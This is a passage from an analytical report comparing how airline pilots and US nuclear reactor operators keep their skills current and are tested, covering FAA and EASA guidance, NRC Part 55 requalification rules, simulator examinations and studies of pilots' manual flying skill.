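SAFO 17007 warns against unsupported quotas, such as a rule that pilots must fly by hand for at least 10 hours a month. The FAA did not give its reasons for the warning, but the case for leaving the decision to crews follows from the rest of its advice. Hand-flying takes up more of both pilots' attention, leaving less for traffic, radio calls and anything that goes wrong. Whether that is safe depends on conditions that the captain can see but a rule-maker cannot, so a quota can push crews to hand-fly at the wrong time.

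The figure of 10 hours a month is also a problem. Suppose a typical flight spends 45 minutes below 29,000 feet, where pilots may hand-fly. The hypothetical long-haul pilot in the discussion of the landings rule makes four flights a month and shares the flying with three colleagues, and so could hand-fly for about 45 minutes a month. The short-haul pilot, who flies about 27 legs a month, could reach 20 hours. A 10-hour quota would therefore be impossible for the long-haul pilot and easy for the short-haul pilot. No one has shown that 10 hours is enough, or that the hours need to be monthly.

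These are good arguments against a quota of hours, but they don't show that leaving hand-flying to the captain works. Captains can only use their discretion within the airline's policy. Asiana's policy favoured automation, as did those of two of the nine airlines the US auditors visited. In Europe, EASA found that policies ranged from full automation except on takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Under a policy of full automation, a captain has almost no discretion over hand-flying.

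A survey of chief pilots and heads or managers of training suggests how airlines are following the advice. Simulation specialist Sunjoo Advani presented it in 2025, in work with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade article, gives the sample as 23 airlines in one place and 22 in another. Some 30 per cent, or about seven airlines, admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency, and about 17 per cent trained manual flying only in simulators. Most respondents favoured practice on the line, but they disagreed over whether to make any of it mandatory. Advani was wary of compulsion, and said that it "does not always lead to a better solution".

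All the European respondents said that they knew how proficient their pilots were and that they trained manual flying both in simulators and on the line. Halldale does not say how many responded, and Advani questioned some of their answers. Their replies are also hard to reconcile with EASA's account of European airlines that require automation nearly all the time. Airlines that answer a survey about manual flying may be more interested in it than others. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole, though managers have little reason to say they don't know how proficient their pilots are unless that is true.

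The respondents' comments matter more for the argument about quotas, because they explain why a pilot who is allowed to hand-fly might not do so. One obstacle is flight-data monitoring, in which an airline's computers search recorded data for flights that exceeded set limits. Pilots feared that a slightly untidy manual approach would show up there and make them look like "the bad guys". EASA wants airlines to use the same monitoring to manage the risks of manual flying, so an airline that follows the bulletin without reassuring its pilots could discourage the hand-flying it means to permit.

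Another comment was that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones do. If so, leaving the choice to crews means that the pilots who most need practice get less of it. Having a less experienced pilot use the automation may be reasonable on any one flight, since SAFO 17007 tells captains to weigh the crew's experience, but over years it would produce senior pilots who never built up their manual flying skill.

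Airspace also limits a captain's choice to fly by hand. The US auditors counted more than 1,550 procedures that use satellite navigation and cockpit automation to guide aircraft along precise routes, and found that seven of the ten busiest US airports had greatly increased their number of such arrivals between 2010 and 2013. These routes make better use of crowded airspace, and the FAA was promoting them while it urged airlines to find opportunities for manual flying. The auditors expected these opportunities to shrink further. Their evidence suggests that an airline could follow the FAA's advice and still see its pilots hand-fly less each year.

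The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the US pilots' union, wants pilots to hand-fly throughout their careers. In *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*, Ewing quotes its first vice president, Wendy Morse, a Boeing 787 captain, as saying they should "go back to our roots". Ewing cites no survey of members to support this position and reports no call for a compulsory minimum. ALPA also opposes flying airliners with one pilot, so it has a wider interest in showing that human skill matters. Niles, in *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder*, pointed out that the FAA published its 2022 circular on the same day that EASA asked ICAO to begin developing standards for single-pilot airliners.

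The FAA's exception for quotas based on scientific evidence is hard to use. To find out how much practice is enough, researchers would have to compare pilots' skill with how much they fly by hand, and in 2016 most of the airlines the auditors visited were not measuring hand-flying. Regulators could require airlines to record it without setting a minimum number of hours. An airline that noted how much automation its pilots used on each landing would only have to add up the figures and report them. Captains would still decide when to fly by hand, and the FAA could see whether its advice had any effect.

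If the record showed that some pilots hardly ever flew by hand, requiring a small number of manual exercises over a long period would be easier to defend than requiring a number of hours each month. Even a long-haul pilot with three landings a quarter could fly one fully manual arrival every three months, for example, and the crew could wait for a quiet airport and good weather. A pilot who found no suitable day could do it in a simulator. Such a rule would still be arbitrary until someone tested its effect on skill.

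## Shifts, exams and active licences for reactor operators

Each US reactor operator must carry out a set list of exercises at fixed intervals, a kind of requirement that pilots lack. Part 55 of the NRC's regulations makes these exercises a condition of the licence, along with a minimum number of shifts, a yearly operating test and a written examination. The company that runs the plant sets and grades the tests. Since 1994 the NRC has mostly inspected the companies' testing, though it still examines first-time applicants itself.

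According to eCFR, a licence covers only the controls it specifies at a single plant. It lasts six years but ends early if the holder leaves the company or the company decides the holder no longer needs it. A list of current licences therefore excludes people who have left, unlike a list of everyone who passed the first examination.

### Two years of shifts

To keep a licence active, a reactor operator must work at least five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, or seven 8-hour shifts at a plant that uses them. Over a two-year requalification programme, that comes to forty 12-hour shifts, or 480 hours. At research reactors and other non-power reactors, the minimum is only four hours a quarter.

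This minimum is low. Sixty hours is less than an eighth of the 520 or so that someone on a 40-hour week works in a quarter, and an operator on a regular crew will pass it within weeks. It matters mainly for licence holders who have moved to other work at the plant, such as training or planning, and return to the control room just often enough to stay active. Like the long-haul pilots with three landings a quarter, they are formally as current as colleagues who practise far more.

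Operators' shifts are counted in fixed calendar quarters, whereas a pilot's 90-day window moves forward daily. An operator could work five shifts from 1 to 5 January, spend the spring on a project elsewhere in the plant, and work five more from 26 to 30 June. Both quarters meet the minimum, so the licence stays active despite a gap of 172 days. Another operator who works only four shifts in the first quarter, all in the last week of March, becomes inactive on 1 April despite having worked only days earlier, and needs the 40 supervised hours to resume. A count of staff who could take over is therefore more useful if it includes the date of each person's last shift as well as whether the licence is active.

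The rule also gives no formula for combining shifts of different lengths. Three 12-hour shifts and three 8-hour shifts total 60 hours, the same as five 12-hour shifts, but they meet neither minimum as written. A plant that accepts such combinations should be able to show an auditor its authority to do so.

### What the programme must include

Each requalification programme must promptly follow the last, so an operator is almost always in the middle of one. The lectures range from reactor theory to emergency procedures and radiation safety, and concentrate on subjects where examination results and experience at the plant show a need. Operators must regularly review all the abnormal and emergency procedures. They must also keep up with changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence, since an operator who has forgotten nothing can still lose competence when the plant changes. A recent-landings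 rule has no equivalent requirement.

The regulation then lists 27 control manipulations and plant events. Operators must practise 12 of them, such as startups and coolant leaks, every year, and the other 15, such as a reactor trip or a broken main steam line, every two years. One of the yearly items applies only to gas-cooled reactors, so an operator at an ordinary US plant has at most 26 to practise, for a total of at most 37 exercises over two years. The airline rule requires at least 24 landings in the same period, but they can all be very similar.

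Operators may do any of the exercises on the list on a simulator instead of the real plant, which is the only sensible choice for most of the emergencies. Senior reactor operators get credit for directing someone else's actions, so they can complete the whole list without touching a control. That suits a job that is mostly directing others, but a company that expects its senior staff to fill in at the controls should check how they earned the credit.

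Not every plant has to follow the list. The NRC may instead approve a programme that uses a "systems approach to training", in which the plant analyses the job, trains people for the tasks it finds, and revises the training according to how they perform. This lets a plant spend time where its own operators are weak, but it makes plants harder to compare because two operators with identical licences may have practised different things.

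### The tests and what happens after a failure

The annual operating test requires operators to show that they understand and can perform a broad sample of the actions covered by the original licensing test. The operator in our example would take two of these tests and one comprehensive written examination over the two years.

Part 55 requires operators to pass but sets no pass mark. The customary 80 per cent for the written paper comes from the NRC's guidance for examiners. In the operating test, evaluators judge whether operators and crews carried out particular actions correctly, so a single percentage would be less useful to an auditor.

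Failing a test does not cancel the licence. The NRC may require the operator to complete more training and submit evidence of it before returning to licensed duties. Under the regulation's standard programme, the plant must offer an accelerated course to anyone whose results clearly show the need. An operator who fails the written exam in month 22 may still hold a licence and have worked enough shifts that quarter to count as active. A manager counting available staff by licences or shifts would include this person unless they also checked the latest test result.

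| Requirement | How often | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts | Every calendar quarter | The plant |
| 12 listed exercises | Every year | The plant |
| 15 other listed exercises | Every two years | The plant |
| Operating test | Every year | The plant, unless the NRC decides to give the test |
| Written examination | Once per programme of up to 24 months | The plant, unless the NRC decides to give the examination |
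| Medical examination | Every two years | A physician, with the plant certifying the result at renewal |
| Licence renewal | Every six years | The NRC, largely on the plant's evidence |

At renewal, the operator reports roughly how many hours they have operated the plant, but the regulation sets no minimum for the six-year term. The plant certifies that the operator is medically fit and has completed the requalification programme. The operator must also show that they have done the job competently and safely, for which the NRC may accept a certificate from the employer. The NRC then checks that the operator has passed the required tests, that the plant still needs them, and that their past performance is satisfactory, including any violations or reprimands on file. An operator who applies at least 30 days before the licence expires can keep working under it until the NRC decides.

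Much therefore depends on the employer's word. For a few years the NRC required a test of its own as well.

### Why the NRC stopped examining every operator

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress directed the NRC to set requirements for operators' simulator training and for NRC-run requalification examinations. The resulting 1987 rule let the NRC examine operators itself instead of accepting a plant's certificate that they had passed. It also required every operator to pass an NRC-run written examination and operating test once during each six-year licence.

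The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994), the Federal Register notice that ended this second requirement, reports that the examination pass rate for individual operators had risen from 83 to 91 per cent by fiscal year 1991, and the rate for plants' programmes from 81 to 90 per cent. The NRC had judged unsatisfactory 10 of the first 79 programmes it evaluated, but only 6 of the next 120. It concluded that its examiners were largely repeating work the plants already did.

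The NRC also thought testing individuals was a poor way to find the cause of bad performance, which was usually the plant's training. Two-thirds of the unsatisfactory programmes had significant problems with emergency operating procedures. Some plants had not trained operators on challenging simulator scenarios, or had not retrained them after revising the procedures. The NRC believed regular inspections would have caught these problems sooner, because it could send inspectors where performance was poor instead of scheduling examinations by licence expiry date. One industry commenter said plants commonly made up examination crews from people whose six-year licences were about to expire, so the NRC was testing teams that did not normally work together.

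Cost was a further reason. The NRC expected to spend $1.4 million a year on inspections instead of $2.85 million on examinations, and the plants together expected to save $1.24 million a year. Most of the NRC's saving would come from spending less on contractors. Its own staffing for the work would fall only from the equivalent of 13.5 people to 11, so it was changing what its staff did more than reducing their number.

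Of 42 public comments, 36 supported ending the requirement. Vermont, one of the two states that objected, argued that the NRC had discovered the unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant because of the examinations it now wanted to stop. The NRC replied that inspections would also have revealed the problems. That may be right, since inspectors would have graded some of the tests themselves, but the claim was hypothetical because the examinations had already found the problems.

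Illinois objected that plants were unlikely to maintain the quality of their training without periodic independent testing. It proposed routine inspections and an independent test every six years, taken by all licensed operators at the same time. The NRC adopted only the inspections.

The evidence in the notice doesn't settle Illinois's objection. Pass rates rose while every operator still faced an NRC examination, so the rise doesn't show what plants would do without one. In an NRC pilot from August to December 1991, NRC examiners and the plants' evaluators graded the same crews independently, and their results agreed. The NRC found the plants' evaluators competent and "aggressive in finding deficiencies", but these evaluators knew that examiners were grading the same crews. French flight inspectors had a similar problem at Air France, where crews knew what the inspectors expected to see.

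### The conflict of interest

A plant now writes and grades its own tests and certifies the results to the NRC. When an operator fails, the plant has to retrain them and may have to cover their shifts. Passing a weak operator creates no immediate problem, and may never create one if the plant runs steadily. The plant also keeps the banks of questions and simulator scenarios used to build the tests. If it reuses items that operators have seen, scores can rise without any gain in skill.

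Plants also have reasons to grade strictly. An operator's mistake can shut a reactor down for days, which costs far more than a retest, and an accident would cost more still. A plant's own evaluators also know its equipment and procedures better than a visiting examiner does. The NRC kept its power to examine operators itself, so a company that grades too generously risks losing control of its tests.

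An organisation designing its own scheme could separate these roles without handing everything to an outsider. For example, the unit that needs the staff could write the test while another unit grades it, or an outside examiner could retest a random tenth of the people each year. Illinois's proposal would have cost more, but it would also have shown whether pass rates depended on who was grading.

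### How inspectors grade a programme

Under the 1994 arrangements, NRC inspectors watch the plant's evaluators give written examinations and operating tests. They grade some of the tests alongside the evaluators, interview staff, and review how the plant has been operating. Two inspectors can do the on-site work in a week. The NRC planned to inspect each plant at least once every two years, but said it would consider skipping the on-site visit for plants that performed well.

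A plant's examinations may last several weeks, so inspectors see only part of them. If a hypothetical plant tests one of its six crews each week, and one crew is weak, a visit in a randomly chosen week will miss that crew five times out of six. Parallel grading instead checks whether the evaluators apply the standard correctly. One week may be enough to reveal evaluators who are always lenient, but if they are lenient only when nobody is watching, inspectors have to look for it in the records and in how the crews perform on real shifts.

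The notice gives four examples of conditions that could lead the NRC to examine operators itself, "for cause":

- an inspection that shows an ineffective programme;
- operating problems in which operator error played a major part;
- a poor NRC rating for plant operations because of the operators' performance;
- allegations of serious deficiencies in training.

None of these is a fixed failure rate. The Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, has since replaced the periodic ratings. Inspectors now record findings and rank them by safety significance. Under the guidance for that process, inspectors usually record a finding on test results when more than 20 per cent of the operators or crews tested fail. The airline rule on trainees' checks uses the same figure.

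A failure rate is hard to interpret when the plant does the grading. Suppose two plants each have 50 equally capable operators, and the stricter plant fails 11 of them (22 per cent) while the other fails four. Only the stricter plant crosses the threshold, although its results are more reliable. Inspectors therefore need to compare how the plants grade before they compare failure rates. An auditor who receives pass rates from several departments of one firm needs to do the same.

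These inspections may also become less thorough. NRC staff asked the Commission, the agency's governing body, to approve changes that would let them concentrate on matters of higher safety significance. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the Commission has since approved the largest revisions in the history of the oversight process, which cut resources for safety inspections by about 38 per cent. The revisions also change how inspectors screen findings, so the 20 per cent figure may be out of date and is worth checking against the current guidance. If requalification inspections shrink along with the rest, the NRC will depend more on the plants' certificates for the assurance that Illinois wanted from an independent test.

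### What is changing

Some new reactors will come under Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026 and gives companies an alternative way to license commercial plants, including designs that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. The NRC wrote the older requirements mainly for water-cooled reactors. Part 53's requalification terms are in § 53.780 rather than § 55.59, and they do not change the terms for operators at existing plants. A company with plants under both frameworks should check the rules that govern each plant rather than assume that five shifts a quarter defines a current operator at all of them. The NRC is also developing Part 57 for microreactors and other reactors whose accidents would have limited consequences.

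Operator testing has also changed without a new rule. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing*, a slide deck from February 2026, describes a closer link between how mistakes in operating tests are graded and how much they matter for safety. The NRC has also moved questions on general reactor knowledge into each plant's written examination. Such changes make pass rates from different years harder to compare, because a higher rate may reflect a change in marking rather than better operators.

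The same slides list Part 55 itself for revision, with a proposal due in April 2026. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) includes Part 55 among eight parts of the regulations that the planned rule would amend. *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that the NRC unveiled the proposal on 11 September. The proposal is part of the agency's response to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing.

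The NRC has announced ten changes, including one that would add flexibility for licensing control-room staff and another that would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The announcement does not specify new numbers of shifts or different intervals between tests. "Flexibility" could mean easier terms for keeping a licence active, or it could concern only how people obtain a licence. An auditor can check the proposed text in docket NRC-2025-1138 for the exact amendments, particularly any changes to § 55.53(e) on shifts, § 55.59(a) on the tests, and § 55.59(c)(5) on records. The records paragraph matters most for a count of staff, because nobody outside the plant could check a pass without the stored answers and test results.

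The September proposal was not yet final in October 2026, when the NRC completed a separate rule on using data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order. The proposal allowed 30 days for public comment after publication in the Federal Register, and the NRC may alter it in response to comments. Until a final version takes effect, the existing shift minimums and test intervals determine which operators are current.

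## Simulator tests of reactor and airline crews

Reactor operators take much of their practical test in a simulator. The US requirement for this goes back to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which the crew's training simulator could not reproduce.

### What the Three Mile Island crew misread

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The reactor tripped, and a relief valve opened to release pressure from the cooling system. The valve should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open and the reactor began to lose coolant. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed.

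The crew also relied on the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. The level was rising, so they believed the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. But the pressure had fallen so far that water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half of the core melted.

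The operators at Three Mile Island had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressuriser. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that their simulator could not then show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell. In 1977 a crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the emergency pumps after a relief valve stuck open, though at low power and without serious damage. Because both crews misread the same signs, the fault probably lay mainly in the instruments and the training.

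In 1980 the NRC issued an action plan that required plants to show the relief valve's actual position in the control room, put an adviser with engineering training on each shift, and give operators more practice with accidents. The plan also led plants to rewrite their emergency procedures so that crews respond to symptoms such as falling pressure before they know the cause. In 1987 the NRC made a simulator part of the operating test.

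### Keeping the simulator like the plant

The current simulator requirements, in 10 CFR 55.46, date from 2001. A plant-referenced simulator has the same consoles as the control room of one particular plant and lets operators use that plant's procedures. According to eCFR, it must respond as the plant would to operators' actions and to normal and accident conditions, and must be good enough for all the applicable exercises on the requalification list. A plant can use a different simulator, or the reactor itself, only with the NRC's approval.

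Because plants change, the company must keep testing the simulator against the plant's actual or predicted behaviour for as long as the simulator is in use. It must correct the errors it finds and keep each set of results for four years or until newer results replace them. An applicant for a licence must first make at least five significant changes to reactivity or power. If the company lets applicants do this on the simulator, the simulator must model the most recent load of fuel, so that they do not practise on a core that is no longer in the reactor.

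The rule sets no deadline for correcting simulator faults, and a test can go ahead despite known faults if the company makes the failed results available to the NRC beforehand. The simulator has to respond correctly only to conditions that its designers planned for. The exercise list now includes coolant leaks like the one in 1979, but the rule cannot guarantee a correct response to a combination of conditions that nobody has thought of.

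### One operating test, step by step

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, usually called NUREG-1021, sets out how to build and grade an operating test. NRC examiners use it for first-time applicants and for the requalification tests that the NRC runs itself "when necessary". NUREG-1021 reflects the jobs people do at large water-cooled reactors, so the NRC has separate guidance for other kinds of commercial plant.

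The test has two parts. In the walkthrough, applicants carry out separate tasks one at a time and must succeed at 80 per cent of them. Reactor operator applicants do 15 tasks. In four to six of the control-room and plant tasks, the normal method does not work and the applicant has to find another in the procedures. In the simulator part, a crew, usually of three people, handles a series of faults. One supervises, one works the reactor controls and one looks after the rest of the plant.

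In a hypothetical scenario built around an example in the standards, the crew first gets a briefing like the one at a shift change, including a list of equipment that is out of service. The crew starts a routine test of backup feedwater pump B, but the pump speeds up too much and shuts itself off. The crew ends the test, and the supervisor works out which limits in the plant's licence now apply. The crew learns that the pump is unreliable but available in an emergency. Next, an automatic controller fails, and an operator has to control the equipment by hand.

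Then the main feedwater supply fails and the reactor trips. The water level in the steam generators falls, and backup pump A starts but shuts itself off, as pump B did earlier. The crew has to remember pump B, reset it by hand and restore the flow. The examiners count pump A's failure as a new event because it calls for different actions than the first pump failure.

The examiner discreetly signals the person running the simulator to introduce each fault, preferably when the plant reaches a certain state or the crew takes a certain step. On a fixed timetable, a new fault could begin before the crew had a fair chance to respond to the last one. A typical scenario lasts 60 to 90 minutes and has two to four abnormal events, one or two major accidents, and at least one equipment failure after the crew has started the emergency procedures.

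Every first-time applicant must also face at least one event that requires taking manual control of something normally automatic. Reactor operators applying for the senior licence are exempt, because they need not be tested at the controls.

#### Critical tasks

Each scenario includes at least two critical tasks, which are actions that are significant to the safety of the plant and the public. In the example, restoring water from pump B would be one. Taking over an automatic safety system by hand counts as critical only if the system has failed to start on its own.

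A critical task needs a cue to act, feedback on whether the action is working, a possible way to succeed, and a limit that examiners can measure. The standards give "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" as a bad example, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it. A better limit would be the point at which the falling water level forces the crew into a different emergency procedure. If the crew creates an unplanned danger, the examiners can add a critical task afterwards.

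#### Individual and crew grades

Normally each applicant has their own examiner. For a reactor operator, the examiner looks for errors in four areas: diagnosis, use of procedures, operation of the controls, and communication. Applicants for the senior licence also get a separate grade for recognising and applying the limits in the plant's licence. Each area has several factors worth three points each. The examiner deducts one point for an ordinary error, two for a significant error such as causing an avoidable reactor trip, and all three for failing a critical task. Deductions for communication errors are smaller.

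An applicant usually needs an average above 1.8 in every area. Suppose an area has three equally weighted factors. An applicant who fails one critical task scores 0, 3 and 3, which averages 2.0 and passes. If the applicant also makes an ordinary error on another factor in that area, the average falls to 1.67 and the applicant fails. An applicant who fails two critical tasks fails the simulator part regardless of the scores.

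An applicant's error counts even if a colleague corrects it. Examiners work out what would have happened without the correction and grade the applicant on that.

Requalification scenarios use critical tasks to judge the crew as a whole. If nobody restores the flow from pump B in time, the crew has not met an objective safety standard, and good communication would not normally make up for that. If an operator forgets the pump but the supervisor reminds them in time, the crew meets the standard, though an individual grade would still record the lapse.

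#### Whether the test can be failed

In about the first two years of the current edition of NUREG-1021, 99.7 per cent of applicants passed the operating test, according to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024). Examiners recorded 11 failures of critical tasks across 75 operating tests, or roughly one for every 80 applicants, assuming about 12 applicants per test. The high pass rate is not suspicious in itself, because plants train applicants for many months and give them a practice examination before the NRC tests them.

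The review also found that two of the 14 tests it audited closely contained a critical task that nobody could fail. In one, the crew had to perform the task before a certain step in the procedure, but the scenario made that step impossible to complete until the task was done. The NRC had required that a crew could succeed at a critical task, but had not stated directly that it must also be possible to fail. A test designer can check that failure is possible by having someone make the error on purpose during a trial run. Three tests included a total of six time limits with no documented reason.

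### What airline pilots have to show

The traditional US proficiency check is closer to a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as a rejected takeoff, a takeoff with an engine failure, and an approach and landing with an engine out. The examiner compares the flying with published tolerances. A pilot who fails a manoeuvre may get extra training during the check and try again. This is a sensible way to improve the pilot's flying, but a pass may then mean that the pilot could do the manoeuvre only after coaching.

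Many large US airlines instead use the FAA's voluntary Advanced Qualification Program, which relies more on realistic flights with a full crew. It includes "first look" manoeuvres, which pilots fly before any briefing or practice, to show how much skill they have kept since their last session. A firm counting staff who could take over from an automated system would want this kind of result, because staff would not be able to practise just before a real failure.

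#### Stalls after Colgan Air

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, slowed until its control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The NTSB found that his response did not match his training and was more consistent with startle and confusion.

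Stall exercises at the time usually began with the stall warning and rewarded pilots for recovering without losing much height. This taught the wrong priority, because a pilot has to lower the nose to recover, which may mean losing a lot of height. The FAA has since told examiners to put lowering the nose first. A 2010 law passed after the accident led to the FAA's 2013 training rule, which covers full stalls and upsets (unintentionally pitching or banking too far).

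Many flight simulators behaved realistically up to the stall warning but not in a full stall. The FAA tightened its simulator standards in 2016 because practice on an inaccurate model could teach pilots a recovery that would not work in the aircraft.

#### Evidence-based training in Europe

European airlines may replace the fixed checks with evidence-based training, which covers topics its developers chose using data from accidents, incidents and recorded flights. Pilots usually have two simulator modules a year. In each, an instructor assesses the crew as they fly a realistic scenario. The crew then practises demanding manoeuvres and finally trains in further scenarios.

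The instructor grades each pilot on competencies such as communication, workload management and decision-making. Manual flying is a separate competency, so good teamwork should not hide poor handling. The standard scale runs from 1 to 5, and a pilot with the lowest grade needs more training before returning to normal flying.

This method can uncover weaknesses that a list of manoeuvres would miss. A pilot might fly a perfect engine-out approach but take too long to notice that the engine is failing. However, the grades depend more on the instructor's judgement, because no published tolerance defines good decision-making. They also make it harder to count how many people can do a particular task, because a good grade for manual flying doesn't show which manoeuvres the pilot flew.

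### Choices in designing a practical test

Announcing a fault in advance lets an examiner test whether candidates can carry out the response, and it is fair because they all have the same chance to prepare. However, it does not test whether they can notice and diagnose the fault, which is what the crew at Three Mile Island got wrong. Candidates can also rehearse the response just before the test. A surprise fault tests noticing and diagnosis as well, and an experiment with airline pilots suggests that skill on a practised manoeuvre can fall sharply when the problem is unexpected.

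Crews expect something to go wrong during a test, even when the particular fault is a surprise. NUREG-1021 advises examiners not to leave long gaps between faults, because waiting puts extra stress on the crew. The scenario therefore cannot reproduce the situation that worried Bainbridge, an alarm after months of quiet operation. An employer could get closer by running an unannounced exercise in an ordinary week, if someone else covered the real work.

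Crews can also learn about a scenario from crews that have already taken it. When several crews take the same scenario on the same day, the NRC keeps them apart until all have finished, and it does not repeat the scenario on later days. Staff reset the simulator's recorders so that the next crew can't read what happened in the previous run.

Reusing a scenario makes it easier to compare people, departments and years, but candidates learn the answers, as they do with reused exam questions. The NRC therefore requires scenarios to be new or significantly modified, with at least two events that did not appear in the plant's last two licensing examinations. Scenario writers also have to vary the early signs, so that a small leak in a steam generator does not always mean that a large one is coming.

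Varied scenarios are harder to compare. According to the NRC, two scenarios with the same number of faults and critical tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, so a manager under pressure could raise the pass rate by choosing easier ones. One compromise is to include the same event in every scenario, disguise it with different surroundings, and compare people only on that event. The designer would have to replace the event once people learned what it was.

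The choice between individual and crew grades matters most when an employer is counting how many staff can do the job alone. A crew grade better reflects how well the plant is protected, because real crews catch each other's mistakes. But suppose each of three people would miss a particular alarm one time in five, independently of the others. All three would miss it only once in 125 tests, so the crew would nearly always pass. If the employer then counted all three as able to do the job alone, each would still miss the alarm one time in five. A manager could also get a weak person through the test by putting them with two strong ones.

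Individual grades avoid this problem, especially if corrected errors still count, but they can miss poor teamwork and need more examiners. They are enough for work that people do alone. For crew work, it makes sense to record both individual and crew grades and to test people with the colleagues they would work with.

Any in-house examiner has the same conflict of interest as a plant that grades its own operators, while an outside examiner may miss errors peculiar to the site. The NRC's initial operating test involves both sides. The plant can write the test, but the NRC must approve it, and NRC examiners give and grade it. The plant could still train its applicants closely to the test it has written, which is one reason the NRC restricts the reuse of test material.

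European airlines that use evidence-based training have to check whether their instructors grade alike. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, suggests having instructors grade recorded or scripted performances that already have agreed grades, then comparing the results. It calls overly strict instructors "the butcher", lenient ones "Santa Claus" and those who give nearly everyone a 3 "the lazy". An unusual grading pattern doesn't prove bias, since some instructors mostly train pilots who are struggling.

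When nearly every candidate passes, examiners can agree often by chance alone. Suppose two examiners each pass 95 per cent of candidates and agree on 92 per cent of candidates. If each had passed candidates at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 90.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that EASA lists, measures the examiners' agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. In this example it is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

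If nearly all of a firm's staff pass, it cannot learn much about its examiners from real test results. It needs recordings of people who should fail or only just pass, mixed with recordings of competent performances. EASA recommends that, over three years, the recordings show each competency at two or more levels and no instructor see the same recording twice.

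## Evidence on skill loss and on whether the rules prevent it

In several simulator experiments, working airline pilots fell below their own licensing standards when they had to fly by hand, and those with more recent practice did better. The experiments are weaker evidence on the recency rules, because the pilots were on normal flying duties and nearly all of them must have complied with the rules already.

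### How pilots rate themselves and how they fly

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 US airline pilots during their recurrent training. Each flew five manoeuvres in a simulator, with no briefing beforehand and no autothrottle, flight director or map display. The manoeuvres were a takeoff, an engine failure at the speed where it is too late to stop on the runway, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot climbs away instead of landing. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest US pilot qualification, and a 3 was the level of a basic instrument pilot.

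The average grade was significantly below 4 on all five manoeuvres. It was highest for takeoffs, at 3.2, and lowest for holding, at less than 2.4. Pilots rarely if ever fly a hold on raw data in normal service. A grade of 2 meant a major deviation lasting more than ten seconds, such as an approach needle at the end of its scale.

The pilots were more confident than these grades warranted. In a survey, 53 per cent strongly agreed that they could fly the takeoff, engine failure, approach and missed approach on raw data, and the other 47 per cent somewhat agreed. Yet 79 per cent agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined, so they seem to have thought they had lost some skill but still had enough. Their answers did not correlate with their grades. An employer who asks staff whether they could still do a job by hand may therefore overestimate how many can and misjudge which ones.

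Gillen's results don't directly show a decline in the pilots' skills, because he had no earlier grades for them. The pilots had all met the higher standard once, but probably after preparing for the test, and an unbriefed first attempt is harder.

He also found no significant difference between the 18 narrowbody pilots and the 12 widebody pilots, even though in 20 hours of flying a narrowbody pilot may make 12 to 15 takeoffs and landings and a widebody pilot about two. But with groups that small, he could reliably have detected only a very large difference, about one standard deviation.

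### Recent practice against total experience

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), the larger experiment already mentioned, did find a difference between fleets. The type of fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and recent practice mattered more than total hours, hours on the type or years since flight school. The airline's rostering department picked the 126 pilots at random, which avoided the bias that arises when confident pilots volunteer. In the test, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind, with the cloud base at 270 feet.

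*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights and listed the pilots' recent landings. The last column of the table shows their 30-day averages multiplied by three, for comparison with the legal minimum of three landings in 90 days.

| Group | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Equivalent in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (A320) | 30.1 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 48.3 |
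| Short-haul captains (A320) | 43.0 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 49.8 |
| Long-haul first officers (A340) | 36.4 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 49.8 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

Long-haul crews flew less accurately than short-haul crews, although even the long-haul first officers landed more than twice as often as the rule requires. Complying with the rule therefore did not prevent the difference. The rule may still prevent worse performance, but the experiment could not show this because it included no group of pilots at or below the minimum.

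Age is unlikely to explain the gap, since the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers. Aircraft type is harder to rule out. Airbus designed the A320 and A340 to handle alike, but the A340 weighs over four times as much, and the researchers acknowledged that this difference could have affected the results.

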